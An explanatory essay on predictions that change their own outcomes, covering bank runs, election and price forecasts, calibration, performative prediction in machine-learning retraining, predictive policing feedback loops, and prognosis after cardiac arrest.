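More than one published forecast of a bank run can be accurate. Suppose that after a forecast that a share f of depositors will withdraw their money, the share who actually withdraw is g(f) = 3f² − 2f³. A forecast of 40% then leads 35.2% to withdraw, and a forecast of 60% leads 64.8% to do so. The forecast is accurate when g(f) = f, which happens at 0%, 50% and 100%.

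The middle fixed point, 50%, is unstable because the slope of g there is 1.5, so a small departure grows by about half each round. If depositors expect 55% to withdraw this week, and after that expect each week to match the last, the share withdrawing is 57.5% in the first week, 61.1% in the second and 66.4% in the third, and it passes 98% in the seventh. If they start by expecting 45%, the share falls towards zero. At 0% and 100% the slope is zero, so small disturbances die out; for example, if depositors expect 5% to withdraw, only 0.7% do.

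A forecaster whom everyone believes could therefore publish either "nobody will withdraw" or "everybody will withdraw" and be right. Her choice would decide whether the bank survives, but a perfect record would not show whether she had chosen well. Harel writes that self-fulfilling reactivity "can only help us predict". That is true of her accuracy, but she would still need another basis for choosing which accurate forecast to issue.

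Economists have found the same problem in their own models. *Epistemic Limits of Empirical Finance* (2023) traces two later ideas to the 1954 papers. One is John Muth's theory of rational expectations (1961), in which people's expectations match, on average, what the economy then does. Modigliani and Simon both came to dislike this theory. The other is the idea of "sunspot" equilibria from the 1980s, in which an irrelevant signal such as sunspots moves a market only because traders expect it to. When there are several fixed points, something outside the theory has to determine which one occurs.

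Even when people learn from experience, their beliefs may not settle permanently. *Non-Equilibrium Economics* (2026) describes a model by Jean-Philippe Bouchaud and Doyne Farmer in which the chance of an event is an S-shaped function of people's average belief about it, much like the bank example. People learn from outcomes, gradually discount old ones and sometimes make mistakes. Average belief seems to settle near one fixed point, but occasionally it reverses suddenly. The rate of reversals is roughly λe^(−A/λ), where λ is how fast people discount the past and A is a constant. If A is 1, lowering λ from 0.2 to 0.1 makes reversals about 300 times rarer. In such a world, a forecaster could be right for decades and then badly wrong, even though the rules of people's behavior hadn't changed.

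### Knowing the response

A forecaster has to know g to find its fixed point. In a passage that Harel quotes, Grunberg and Modigliani argue that she needs no additional knowledge for this. If she can predict correctly in private, she must already know how people form expectations and act on them, so she can work out how they would react to a public forecast. This holds for someone with a full theory of the market, but not for someone who extrapolates from past outcomes. A ranger who has counted cars at the lake for twenty years without any broadcast forecasts may correctly predict 80% every week and still not know how a broadcast would change that figure.

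A forecaster can reduce the error even with an imprecise estimate of how people will react to the forecast. Suppose the station thinks that each ten points on the forecast lowers attendance by three points, when the real figure is five. It will publish 61.5%, and 49.2% will go. The error is 12 points, compared with 40 if the station had ignored the reaction and published 80%.

Belief is also part of the response. If half of the households ignore the radio and go at the usual rate of 80%, then g(f) = 0.8 − 0.25f and the accurate forecast is 64%. A station that wrongly assumes everyone is listening will publish 53.3%, and 66.7% will go. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, points out that each degree of belief has its own accurate forecast, and that the 1954 theory requires the forecaster to know how far people will believe her. He also recalls a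 result of Kurt Rothschild's from 1964 about a farm market in which growers plan by last season's experience. With a perfect public forecast the price swings less and less until it reaches equilibrium, but with an imperfect one it never gets there. (It might still stay close.)

Palacio-Vera then asks what a forecaster can do if she doesn't know how much people believe her. In his model, people choose between two actions. "Hermits" do the opposite of what they expect most others to do, like drivers choosing between two roads. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, like depositors in a bank run. After each round, people correct their expectations by some fraction of their last error.

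If there are enough hermits and people correct only part of each error, behaviour settles at a level that depends on their incentives, not their initial expectations. The lake works in a similar way. Suppose the station broadcasts 53.3% once, but doubtful households expect only half of that, and each week they correct half of their error. Attendance is 66.7% on the first Sunday, 56.7% on the second and 54.2% on the third, and keeps moving towards 53.3%. The station did not need to know how many people believed it. But its forecast was wrong about the first Sunday, which is the one Grunberg and Modigliani would have asked about. Attendance would also have settled at 53.3% without any broadcast. Palacio-Vera adds that the level has to be unique and that people must reach it before their incentives change. If everyone is a hermit and corrects each error fully, a forecast that people only partly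 believe sets off swings that never stop.

Among trackers, by contrast, any forecast that everyone fully believes comes true, because people do what they expect others to do. Partial belief can make it false. In Palacio-Vera's example, a forecaster knows that the result will be half the figure she publishes. She publishes 7/8 and privately predicts 7/16, so only her private prediction is correct. Palacio-Vera concludes that no correct public prediction is possible in this case. But if the result is half of whatever she publishes, a forecast of zero comes true, as the 1954 theorem requires.

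### Ten voters and a $39.99 price tag

In 1982 the mathematician Karl Egil Aubert objected that Simon was not justified in using continuous variables. Harel illustrates the point with a town of ten voters, where a candidate can get 60% or 70% of the vote but not 62.4%. Audun Øfsti and Dag Østerberg made a related objection the same year in *Self-defeating predictions and the fixed-point theorem*. According to Harel, they argued that voters can't respond smoothly to the exact forecast, because newspapers print 42.8752% as 43% and readers would take the longer figure to mean 43% anyway. In a 1998 letter, the cosmologist John Barrow was still arguing that Brouwer's theorem does not apply to "discrete systems like choices".

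In a small town, there may be no accurate forecast to publish. Suppose six of the ten voters choose a candidate if her forecast is below 50%, but only four do if it is 50% or more. The best forecast is then 50%, and it misses by ten points because she gets 40%. The smallest possible error shrinks as the number of voters grows, provided that large groups don't switch at the same figure. If a million voters each switch sides at a different figure, each switch changes the result by one vote, so some forecast must be right to within one vote. But if 100,000 of them switch at exactly 50%, the result can drop from 55% to 45% at that point, and even the best forecast will miss by five points.

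Rounding usually does little harm. If the radio station broadcasts only whole percentages, it can forecast 53%, and 53.5% will go to the lake, or it can forecast 54%, and 53% will go. The first forecast is off by half a percentage point and the second by one.

Harel's economic example, taken from Richard Henshel, is about price tags. Retailers charge $39.99 because they believe that many shoppers will refuse to pay $40, so demand may drop suddenly at that price. Whether this drop rules out an accurate forecast depends on the resulting prices. Suppose a product will sell for $43 if the published forecast is below $40, but for $38 if the forecast is $40 or more, because buyers lose interest. Then no forecast can be accurate. If the two prices are instead $37 and $35, a forecast of $37 comes true.

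Upward jumps in the result never rule out an accurate forecast. Suppose that in the town of ten voters, a higher forecast for the candidate never reduces her vote. A pollster can imagine publishing 0%. If the result would also be 0%, that forecast is accurate. If the result would be higher, the pollster imagines publishing that result instead, and the next result can't be lower. Each inaccurate forecast is replaced by one at least one vote higher, so with only ten voters the pollster must eventually reach an accurate one. Continuity is therefore needed only where a higher forecast can reduce the candidate's vote.

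Aubert objected more broadly that nobody can establish what is possible in society by mathematics alone. Øfsti and Østerberg likewise thought that Simon's proof depended mainly on its assumptions about society. This is correct, but the theorem is conditional: if people respond continuously, an accurate forecast exists. Only observation can show whether they do. Aubert also thought the proof redundant, because public election forecasts had already come true. But voters may have ignored those forecasts, so their success doesn't answer Morgenstern, who had argued that people's reaction to a forecast makes an accurate one impossible. The theorem shows that an accurate forecast can exist even when people react to it.

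### Weak, strong and vicious reactions

Harel calls a self-defeating reaction weak if it is foreseeable and people have some purpose other than making the forecast fail. Wheat growers who switch crops, for example, want to earn more, not to prove the economist wrong. Harel concludes that an accurate forecast may or may not exist for weak reactions, because the response may jump as the forecast changes, so scientists have to examine each case separately. The price examples above support this conclusion.

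A strong reaction also has some other purpose, but nobody can foresee the reaction. Harel's example is the engineer who stops the asteroid. He follows the economist Bruno Frey, who argued that an innovative reaction is unpredictable by definition, because people would already have used it if anyone had thought of it. Harel says that accurate prediction is always impossible here because nobody can define the response function. "Impossible" has to mean impossible to work out, since a forecaster who can't foresee the engineer's invention might still guess correctly that the asteroid will miss. Harel accepts that inventions upset private predictions too, but notes that an alarming public forecast makes inventions more likely.

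A reaction is vicious if people want the forecast to fail. Harel models it as a game in which a scientist publishes a value and an agent then chooses the actual value. The agent scores 1 if the two differ and 0 if they match, so he always makes them differ. Grunberg and Modigliani had already compared this to matching coins when one player must show his coin first, but they did not think it important in practice. Harel disagrees, and imagines growers who are unhappy with a government-controlled wheat price. They accept a loss and grow less than the ministry's economist predicted, so that he loses his authority and the minister raises the price. Harel suggests that firms may similarly cause some of the shortages that follow real price caps, though he admits they would hide it and other explanations remain.

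In Harel's game the agent controls the outcome completely and wants only to make the prediction wrong, but few real people are in that position. One grower can't change a national harvest, and a grower who cuts back bears the whole loss himself while every grower benefits from the higher price. Even a well-organised group will accept only limited losses to prove a forecast wrong, so an economist can still safely predict that growers will not burn down their own barns.

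Harel concludes that self-defeating reactions sometimes make prediction impossible, and this conclusion does not depend on the vicious case. The government with the water reserve does not want to prove anyone wrong, yet no published probability of a shortage can be accurate. Buck relied on the 1954 theorem to argue that reflexive predictions pose no special problem for forecasters, but that claim is too strong.

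### When the forecast is a probability

Probabilities help when the response to them is gradual, as with the hesitant minister, but they do not help in every case. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended Grunberg and Modigliani's question to markets under uncertainty, where a forecast must be statistically correct. He found that such a forecast may not exist even in otherwise well-behaved economies, unless it relies on a very narrow class of data.

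Forecasting a probability also fails to defeat an opponent who sees the forecast before acting. Foster and Hart (2021), in *Forecast-Hedging and Calibration*, consider weather in which it rains if the forecast chance of rain is below 50% and stays dry otherwise. Every forecast is then wrong by at least 50 percentage points, and the best possible Brier score is 0.25, which a forecaster can get by always answering 50%. An opponent with less control does less damage. If the opponent can only move the chance of rain between 30% and 70%, a forecast of 50% is never more than 20 points from the true chance.

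The forecaster can do better if she is judged by calibration over many days. In 1998 Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that she can guarantee good calibration, whatever the weather, by choosing her forecasts partly at random. She records how often it has rained after each forecast, then sets the probability of choosing each possible forecast today so that today's error tends to offset past errors. Foster and Hart call this "backcasting" because it requires no knowledge of tomorrow's weather. It works only if the opponent must act before seeing the forecast chosen, so it can't be used for published forecasts, which people read before they react.

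Foster and Hart therefore use a more lenient measure, continuous calibration, which pools days with nearly equal forecasts. A forecaster can guarantee continuous calibration without randomness, even if everyone reads the forecast before acting. Against the contrary weather, she might alternate between 49.9% and 50.1%, and it would rain after every 49.9% forecast and stay dry after every 50.1% forecast. Pooled together, these days have a forecast of about 50%, and it rains on half of them. But because the forecast is always about 50%, it is useless to anyone deciding whether to take an umbrella.

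This kind of calibration can be useful when the forecast's readers are players in a game. In *Deterministic Calibration and Nash Equilibrium*, Kakade and Foster (2008) had all the players act on one public forecast of how everyone would play. The forecasts were often close to a Nash equilibrium, in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

A forecaster can do well on more forgiving measures with even simpler methods. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys methods that correct past errors and work even if an opponent chooses each outcome after seeing the forecast. In its simplest example, the forecaster is scored only on the difference between her average forecast and the share of days on which it rained. She says 0% on the first day and then repeats the previous day's outcome, with 100% for rain and 0% for dry. If the weather always does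 the opposite of what she forecasts, she says 0% and it rains, then says 100% and it stays dry, and so on. After 100 days, her average forecast is 50% and it has rained on 50 days, so she scores perfectly even though each forecast was as wrong as possible.

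## Retraining on outcomes the forecast has changed

Companies usually retrain their predictive models on data collected while the previous version was in use. If people react to the model's predictions, the new data partly reflect the old model, just as attendance at the lake partly reflected the radio station's last broadcast. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues worked out the conditions under which repeated retraining settles on a stable model and how good that model is, and machine-learning researchers still use their definitions.

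One of their examples is a bank whose higher interest rates make risky borrowers more likely to default. Suppose all the borrowers are alike, and the bank forecasts that each has a chance f of defaulting. At the interest rate the bank charges for that forecast, the actual chance is 0.2 + 0.5f. The chance of default therefore ranges from 20% at the lowest interest rate, when the forecast is 0%, to 70% at the highest, when the forecast is 100%.

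### Stable and optimal forecasts

The distribution map, D(θ), gives the data that would result from using a model with settings θ. In the loan example, θ is the single number f, and D(f) is a group of borrowers of whom a share 0.2 + 0.5f default. In practice, θ is a long list of numbers, and a model can change who the borrowers are and what is recorded about them, as well as whether they repay. The basic framework assumes that the same model always produces the same data. Later papers allow for the effects of earlier models, since someone who defaulted at last year's high rate still has the debt this year.

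Write Risk(θ, D) for the expected loss of model θ on data D. A model's performative risk is its expected loss on the data that it produces itself:

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ))

A model is optimal if it has the lowest performative risk. It is stable if no other model would do better on the data it has produced, so retraining on that data returns the same model.

Suppose the bank begins with a forecast of 0%. It sees 20% of borrowers default, so it raises the forecast to 20%. Then 30% default, and it raises the forecast again. The forecast approaches 40%, where it stays because 40% of borrowers then default. This stable forecast is also accurate, but a cruder model's may not be. If half of the borrowers default 20% of the time and the other half 60%, a bank that must give everyone the same figure can have a stable forecast of 40% even though that figure is wrong for every borrower.

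If the true chance of default is p, the expected Brier loss of a forecast f is

p(1 − f)² + (1 − p)f² = (f − p)² + p(1 − p)

The term (f − p)² measures how inaccurate the forecast is. The term p(1 − p) measures how uncertain the event is, and even a perfect forecaster has to bear it. It is largest when p is 50%. At the stable forecast of 40% the loss is 0 + 0.24 = 0.24. A forecast of 0 is wrong by 20 points, since 20% of borrowers default, but its loss is only 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. Putting p = 0.2 + 0.5f into the formula gives the loss for any forecast:

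(0.2 + 0.5f)(1 − 2f) + f² = 0.2 + 0.1f

The loss rises steadily with the forecast, so the optimal forecast is 0. This forecast scores better than the accurate one because it makes default rarer, and rare events are easier to predict.

In this case the borrowers benefit too, but only by luck. If the chance of default were instead 0.3 + 0.5f, the loss would be 0.3 − 0.1f and the optimal forecast would be 100%. The bank would charge everyone the highest rate, 80% would default, and it would again score 0.20, compared with 0.24 at the stable forecast of 60%. A real bank would notice that it was losing money, but a modelling team whose only goal was low prediction error would have reason to prefer this forecast, as would a human forecaster paid by the score.

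### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining approaches a single stable model if ε < γ/β. The symbols have these meanings:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most that the data can move when the model changes by one unit. It is 0.5 for the bank, because raising the forecast by ten points makes five more borrowers in every hundred default.
- β, the smoothness, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when the data change by one unit.
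- γ, the strong convexity, is how sharply the loss curves at the least, or how quickly its slope changes as the model moves.

For squared error, the slope is 2(f − o), where o is 1 for a default and 0 otherwise, so β and γ are both 2. The limit γ/β is then 1, and the bank's ε of 0.5 is below it. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. For the bank, this factor is 0.5, which is why the gap to 40% halved each time.

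Above the limit, corrections can overshoot by more each round. For example, a school might give pupils more help the higher their forecast chance of dropping out. Suppose pupils are certain to drop out if the forecast is 20% or less and certain to stay if it is 80% or more, and that between those points their chance of dropping out falls in a straight line as the forecast rises. The stable forecast is 50%, but ε is 1.67. If the school starts at 45%, repeated retraining gives 58%, 36%, 73%, 11%, 100% and 0%, and then alternates between 100% and 0% for ever. The school could fix this by correcting only a third of the error each time, which would move the forecast from 45% to 49.4% and then 49.9%.

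Models with many settings have no such easy fix. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) proved that just above the limit, finding even an approximately stable model can be as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in a general game. They consider an efficient method unlikely for either problem. The result holds even for squared error and data that respond linearly to the model, so the difficulty does not come from retraining alone.

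Whether retraining settles depends on the curvature of the loss as well as on how strongly people react. Suppose the school measures its error by the absolute rather than squared difference between forecast and outcome. This loss has no curvature, and the best single forecast is always 100% if most pupils drop out and 0% if most stay. If a forecast of f makes the chance of dropping out 0.55 − 0.1f, a forecast of 0% makes 55% drop out, so the school switches to 100%. Then only 45% drop out and the school switches back, so retraining never settles even though the reaction is weak.

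Perdomo and colleagues also tried retraining in a simulation built from the records of 18,357 borrowers. Simulated applicants adjusted three of their ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, to lower the risk the current model predicted for them, but their actual chance of default did not change. Retraining settled within a few rounds when applicants reacted weakly and failed to settle when they reacted strongly. A slower method, which corrected the model by one small step per round, also settled for weak reactions, although none of the tested reaction strengths met the condition that guarantees it. Meeting the conditions therefore guarantees that retraining will settle, but it can also settle when they are not met.

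A more serious problem is that people often act on a prediction only when it crosses a threshold. A doctor may treat every patient whose risk is above 10%, so a tiny change in the model can determine whether a patient is treated. No finite ε describes such a jump, and there may be no stable model, just as there was no accurate forecast for the government with the water reserve. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) avoids the problem by letting the forecaster choose at random among several models. The mixture is stable if no single model would have done better on the data the mixture produced.

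That government could pick 49% or 50% at random with equal probability, much like the forecaster who alternated between 49.9% and 50.1% against the contrary weather. Its average Brier loss would be 0.255. Always saying 50% would have scored 0.250 on the same outcomes, which is hardly better.

Farina and Perdomo proved that any learning method with "no regret" produces such mixtures. A method has no regret if its average loss ends up no worse than that of the best single model chosen in hindsight, as is true of many common methods. A forecaster can run one of them, keep the successive models and pick among them at random, and the mixture will be close to stable however people respond. But the mixture may still be a poor guide, like the forecasts for the contrary weather.

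The method also requires many models, and each must be released before anyone can see how people react to it. A large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but release a new model only a few dozen times a year. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) describe a faster method for convex losses, where making the mixture ten times closer to stable adds a fixed number of releases instead of multiplying them. They also show that if people's reactions are weak enough to meet the older condition, averaging the models in the mixture gives a single stable model. They call the older restrictions on how strongly models influence people "patently false in practice", which is fair wherever decisions depend on a cutoff.

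### Learning and steering

The bank can easily recognise a stable model by checking that no other forecast fits its latest data better, but it cannot recognise an optimal model this way. When the bank forecasts 40%, 40% of borrowers default, and on those data a forecast of 0 would have a loss of 0.40. A forecast of 0 would score best in use, but it looks far worse than the current forecast, and the bank would have to try it to find out. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data they produce never contradict them.

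They separate the two ways of lowering performative risk. If φ is the model in use and θ a possible replacement, then

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

Learning reduces Risk(θ, D(φ)) by finding a model that fits the world as it is. Steering reduces the bracketed difference by changing the world so that the model fits it better. When a bank changes its forecast from 40% to 0, the sum is 0.40 + (0.20 − 0.40) = 0.20. The new forecast's risk on the old data is 0.16 higher than the old forecast's, but steering lowers the risk by 0.20.

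Perdomo and colleagues gave some reassurance to people who retrain and ignore steering by proving that stable and optimal models are never more than 2Lε/γ apart, where L is the most that the loss can change when a data point changes by one unit. For the bank, L is 1, so the limit is 50 percentage points, which is a weak guarantee on a scale from 0 to 100. The actual distance is 40 points.

*Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) showed that a stable model can have the highest performative risk of any model. If ε is below γ/(2β), half the limit for retraining, and the data meet a technical condition that the loan example satisfies, performative risk is shaped like a bowl, and a forecaster can find the optimum by moving downhill. The bank's ε of 0.5 is exactly at this limit, which is why its loss is a straight line. A slightly stronger reaction would make the loss an upside-down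 bowl.

| Chance of default | Stable forecast | Its loss | Optimal forecast | Its loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 + 0.25f | 26.7% | 0.196 | 15% | 0.189 |
| 0.2 + 0.5f | 40% | 0.240 | 0% | 0.200 |
| 0.2 + 0.6f | 50% | 0.250 | 0% or 100% | 0.200 |
| 0.3 + 0.5f | 60% | 0.240 | 100% | 0.200 |

If the chance is 0.2 + 0.6f, the bank's retraining still converges, but to 50%, the forecast with the highest loss. Whether that is a failure depends on what the forecast is for. An accurate forecast of 50% is more useful to a borrower who wants to know her risk than a forecast of 0% or 100% that has a lower loss. Finding the optimal model is still difficult. According to Farina and Perdomo, every known method makes significant simplifying assumptions about the distribution map.

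A forecaster can steer only people who respond to its forecasts. *Performative Power* (Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner, 2022) proposed a measure of how far a firm could move the people who use its service. For each change the firm could make, the measure averages over everyone the expected distance between a person's data with and without the change. The firm's performative power is the largest of these averages. If the distance is the change in a borrower's chance of default, and the bank now forecasts 40%, its power is 30 points, because it could raise the chance from 40% to 70% but lower it only to 20%.

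A firm with no performative power can learn to predict outcomes but cannot steer them. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare it to a small seller who has to accept the market price. In a simple theoretical model, a monopoly has the most power, the ability to personalise predictions adds to a firm's power, and two firms with interchangeable services have none. A firm with power may still gain nothing from steering. If the chance of default were 0.25 + 0.5f, the bank could move it anywhere between 25% and 75% by changing its forecast, f, but every forecast would have a loss of 0.25. Researchers can estimate performative power from field data because measuring it does not require a full model of the market.

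### When predictions decide where data are collected

A prediction can also distort a model's data without affecting the outcome. A bank learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, so its records never show which applicants it wrongly rejected. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, includes this among several kinds of feedback loop. The best-known case is predictive policing, in which patrols add to the crime records that the software learns from.

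*To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016) argues that predictive policing software predicts future policing rather than future crime. Lum and Isaac applied the published algorithm of PredPol, a large American vendor, to drug crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated actual drug use separately, by combining a national health survey with a simulated population that matched the city's. Estimated drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere. The algorithm would have directed extra patrols at black residents at roughly twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was about equal.

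To test for feedback, they ran the algorithm for each day of 2011 and added 20% to the crimes recorded wherever it sent patrols. They included these extra crimes in the data for later predictions. Compared with a run without the extra crimes, the predicted crime rate in the targeted places rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

Critics objected that PredPol does not predict drug crime, and that the estimates would be wrong if people used drugs away from home. In HRDAG's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, Lum answered that the feedback would occur even if the estimates were wrong. Her answer is right, but the size of the effect depends on the 20% figure, which was assumed. The Markup (2021) also pointed out that the study did not use predictions any police force had received. Vendors had not published the data such a study would need.

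Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, explained the feedback with an urn. It contains a red ball for each crime on record in area A and a black ball for each one in area B. Every day someone draws a ball, sends an officer to the matching area and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, another ball of the same colour goes in. When the areas have equal crime, each area's share of patrols settles at a level set by the starting records and early luck. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share is equally likely.

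If officers find a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols in the model. B's records grow slightly faster, which brings more visits and makes its records grow faster still. With rates this close, the process is very slow. Starting from 100 records each, and ignoring chance, B would need about 200,000 records before it got twice as many patrols as A. A larger difference between the rates would speed this up, and so would discarding old records.

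Ensign and colleagues then ran the urn model with Oakland figures, removing 1% of the balls each day. They compared the area with the most recorded drug incidents (609) to a randomly chosen area with 7. Estimated drug use would justify sending 61% of patrols to the first area, but all of them ended up going there in the simulation. Counting crimes reported by residents as well as those discovered by officers reduced the error but did not eliminate it.

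Their correction discards discovered crimes in proportion to patrols. Suppose area A gets 900 visits and area B gets 100, and officers find a crime on 10% of visits to each. The records show 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's and 10% of B's leaves 9 in each, which correctly shows that the areas are equal. Crimes reported by residents need no discount, because they don't depend on where patrols go. With this filter on its input, the simulated PredPol's predictions varied noisily around the correct shares.

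The correction assumes that a visit reveals crime at the same rate as crime occurs. If officers search people more aggressively in one area, the same number of visits produces more records there, and the filter does not correct for this. It also cannot help with an area that gets no patrols, since there is nothing to adjust.

The available field evidence concerns a different use of the software. Between 2011 and 2013, three Los Angeles police divisions used patrol maps drawn by either the algorithm or police analysts, chosen at random each day, and did not tell officers which they had. *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?* (Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, 2018) found no significant difference in the ethnic mix of arrests between the two kinds of day. Arrests roughly doubled inside the areas the algorithm marked, but enough additional crimes occurred there that arrests per crime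 did not increase. Brantingham and Mohler had helped develop the algorithm.

This trial does not refute the simulations. The software predicted burglary and car crime, mostly from victims' reports, which are less exposed to the feedback than drug arrests. The analysts' maps may also have been biased, in which case a lack of difference would not show that either was fair. Both kinds of day took place in the same divisions, so any feedback that built up in the crime records over several months could have affected both.

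## Medical tests that are acted on before they can be refuted

When doctors predict that a patient in a coma will not recover and then withdraw life support, the patient dies and the prediction counts as correct. Nobody can find out whether the patient would have recovered if treatment had continued, just as the bank never learns whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid their loans.

Most of the research is about people whose heart stopped and whom doctors then resuscitated. The brain gets no oxygen while the heart is stopped, so many of these patients are still unconscious days later. Doctors look for several signs of severe brain damage:

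- The pupils do not shrink in bright light and the eyelids do not close when something touches the eye (absent brainstem reflexes).
- An EEG, which records the brain's electrical activity, is almost flat or shows bursts separated by flat stretches.
- The surface of the brain does not respond when a technician stimulates a nerve in the arm.
- The blood contains a lot of neuron-specific enolase, an enzyme that damaged nerve cells release.

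In *Can we learn from hidden mistakes?*, Mertens, King and colleagues (2021) imagine Hans, a 62-year-old man whose tests suggest severe damage. His doctors expect that if he ever woke, his quality of life would be extremely poor, and they agree with his family to withdraw life support. Mertens and colleagues think this can be a highly reasonable decision, but they worry that if the prognosis was wrong, no one can learn from the mistake.

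### A thousand patients

Suppose 1,000 patients are in a coma and 400 of them would recover if doctors kept treating them. A test predicts a poor outcome for 300 patients, 30 of whom would recover with continued treatment. The test is therefore wrong about 30 of the 400 who would recover, a false positive rate of 7.5%.

If doctors keep treating everyone, the 30 patients who wake up despite a bad test result show that the test was wrong about them. If doctors withdraw support from all 300 patients with a bad result, only 370 patients recover, none of whom had a bad result, so the observed false positive rate is 0/370, or zero.

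The recorded false positive rate would be zero for any test used in this way. Suppose the hospital chose its 300 patients by drawing lots. About 120 of them would have recovered, so the lottery's true false positive rate is 30%. But once all 300 had died, its recorded rate would also be zero.

In practice, doctors withdraw support after only some bad results. If they withdrew it from a random half of the 300 patients, 15 of the 30 who could recover would survive, and the observed false positive rate would be 15/385, or 3.9%. If they withdrew it from nine in ten, the rate would be 0.8%. Readers therefore learn little from a published false positive rate unless they also know how often doctors acted on the test.

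Once doctors withdraw support because of a neurological prognosis, the outcome almost never contradicts that prognosis. *Implementation of locally processed neuron-specific enolase is associated with improved guideline-concordant neuroprognostication* (2026) describes 69 such patients, of whom 68 died in hospital and one was transferred.

Researchers have no good way to fill this gap from the records alone. In the example, they could count all 300 deaths as correct predictions, which gives a false positive rate of zero. They could assume that all 300 patients would have recovered, which gives 300/670, or 45%. Or they could leave the 300 out, but then no patients with a bad result remain to check.

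Mertens and colleagues call the prediction transformative for the 30 patients who would have recovered, because acting on it changed their outcome. They call it operative for the other 270, because acting on it brought about a poor outcome that would have happened anyway. Ethical discussion has focused on the first 30. But doctors cannot tell which patients belong to which group, so the 270 correct predictions provide no evidence for the test either.

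### How hidden errors spread to new tests

Doctors do find out when a prediction was too hopeful. In the example, 700 patients have a reassuring result and stay on life support, and 330 of them do badly anyway. Doctors see all 330 of these mistakes but none of the 30 overly gloomy predictions. The mistakes they see are also distressing, since some of these patients survive in a condition they would never have accepted. Mertens and colleagues suspect that this experience makes doctors lean further towards predicting poor outcomes. This is plausible, but they do not measure it.

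The hidden errors can also distort the evaluation of a better test. A perfect new test would identify exactly the 600 patients who cannot recover. If researchers try it in the same hospital without telling the doctors its results, the doctors will keep relying on the old test. The hospital will then record 630 poor outcomes, including 30 that occurred only because the old test wrongly classed those patients as unable to recover. The perfect test will seem to have missed 30 cases, while a worse test that repeated the old one's mistakes would seem flawless.

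Established tests do make such mistakes. Mertens and colleagues cite an estimated false positive rate of 7.7% for the nerve-stimulation test, close to the figure in the example.

If doctors can see a new test's results, they may act on them and so bring about the outcome the test predicted. In one review, only 9 of the 73 studies reported that the treating doctors did not know the results of the test under study. Keeping results from doctors is not always good for patients, however. A continuous EEG, for instance, may help to predict recovery, but it can also reveal seizures that need treatment.

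Software that learns from hospital records can create a further problem. Suppose a model correctly gives the 300 patients with bad results a 10% chance of recovery. Doctors withdraw support, none of the 300 recovers, and retraining lowers the forecast to zero. The forecast is now stable in the sense of the previous section.

Mertens and colleagues recommend that researchers allow for the old test's estimated errors when they judge a new one, withhold results from the treating doctors where possible, and exclude any patient whose doctor asked to see the results. They also advise against training models on outcomes that existing tests have influenced. Because these rules would leave many studies short of data, Mertens and colleagues suggest working with hospitals in countries where doctors rarely withdraw life support.

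### Asking experts what would have happened

Elmer, Coppler and colleagues (2025), in *Recovery Potential in Patients After Cardiac Arrest*, asked specialists to estimate the missing outcomes. They used the records of 2,391 adults treated at one American centre between 2010 and 2022. Of these, 620 regained consciousness and left hospital alive, and 340 either left hospital still unresponsive or met the criteria for brain death. The other 1,431 had uncertain outcomes, because they had died in circumstances where more treatment might have made a difference. The recovery rate could therefore be anywhere from 26%, if none of them would have recovered, to 86%, if all of them would have.

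Thirty-eight experts from several countries, working in groups of three or four, spent a total of 1,032 hours reviewing the 1,431 cases. They saw a summary of each case with the original brain scans and EEGs, and could ask for more details from the patient's record. Each expert then independently estimated how likely the patient would have been to wake up and leave hospital alive if life support had continued.

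| Estimated chance of recovery | At least one expert chose it | Every expert chose it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 913 cases (63.8%) | 227 cases (15.9%) |
| 5% or more | 443 cases (31.0%) | 70 cases (4.9%) |
| 10% or more | 203 cases (14.2%) | 18 cases (1.3%) |

The 63.8% is the share of cases in which at least one expert in the group put the chance of recovery at 1% or higher, not the share of patients who would have lived. The median estimate was below 1%. If each of the 913 patients had exactly a 1% chance, about nine would have recovered. Elmer and colleagues chose the 1% threshold because medical staff and others in an earlier international survey had considered it important for such decisions. The clearest result may be that experts with the same information disagreed in 48% of cases on whether the chance of recovery reached 1%.

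Only 867 of the 1,431 patients died because of a neurological prognosis. The other 564 died of organ failure or another cardiac arrest. Elmer and colleagues included them because doctors who expected a poor outcome might have held back treatments such as dialysis without recording it. That is possible, but many of the 564 may have died despite full treatment, so the 63.8% is not an error rate for decisions to withdraw support.

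The experts knew that the patients had died, so hindsight may have made the deaths seem more inevitable than they were. They had also learned to judge such cases in hospitals where deaths after doctors withdrew treatment seemed to confirm pessimistic predictions. Experts from the centre that had treated the patients gave lower estimates than outsiders, either because they knew local practice better or because they were defending it.

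As a check, Elmer and colleagues included 30 patients who had recovered, without telling the experts. The median estimate for these patients was above 50%, and no expert put any of them below 25%. But the experts saw information from the whole hospital stay, so these cases were probably easier to judge. Nobody can check the estimates for the patients who died, so expert review can only suggest a range for their missing outcomes.

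### Patients whose treatment continued

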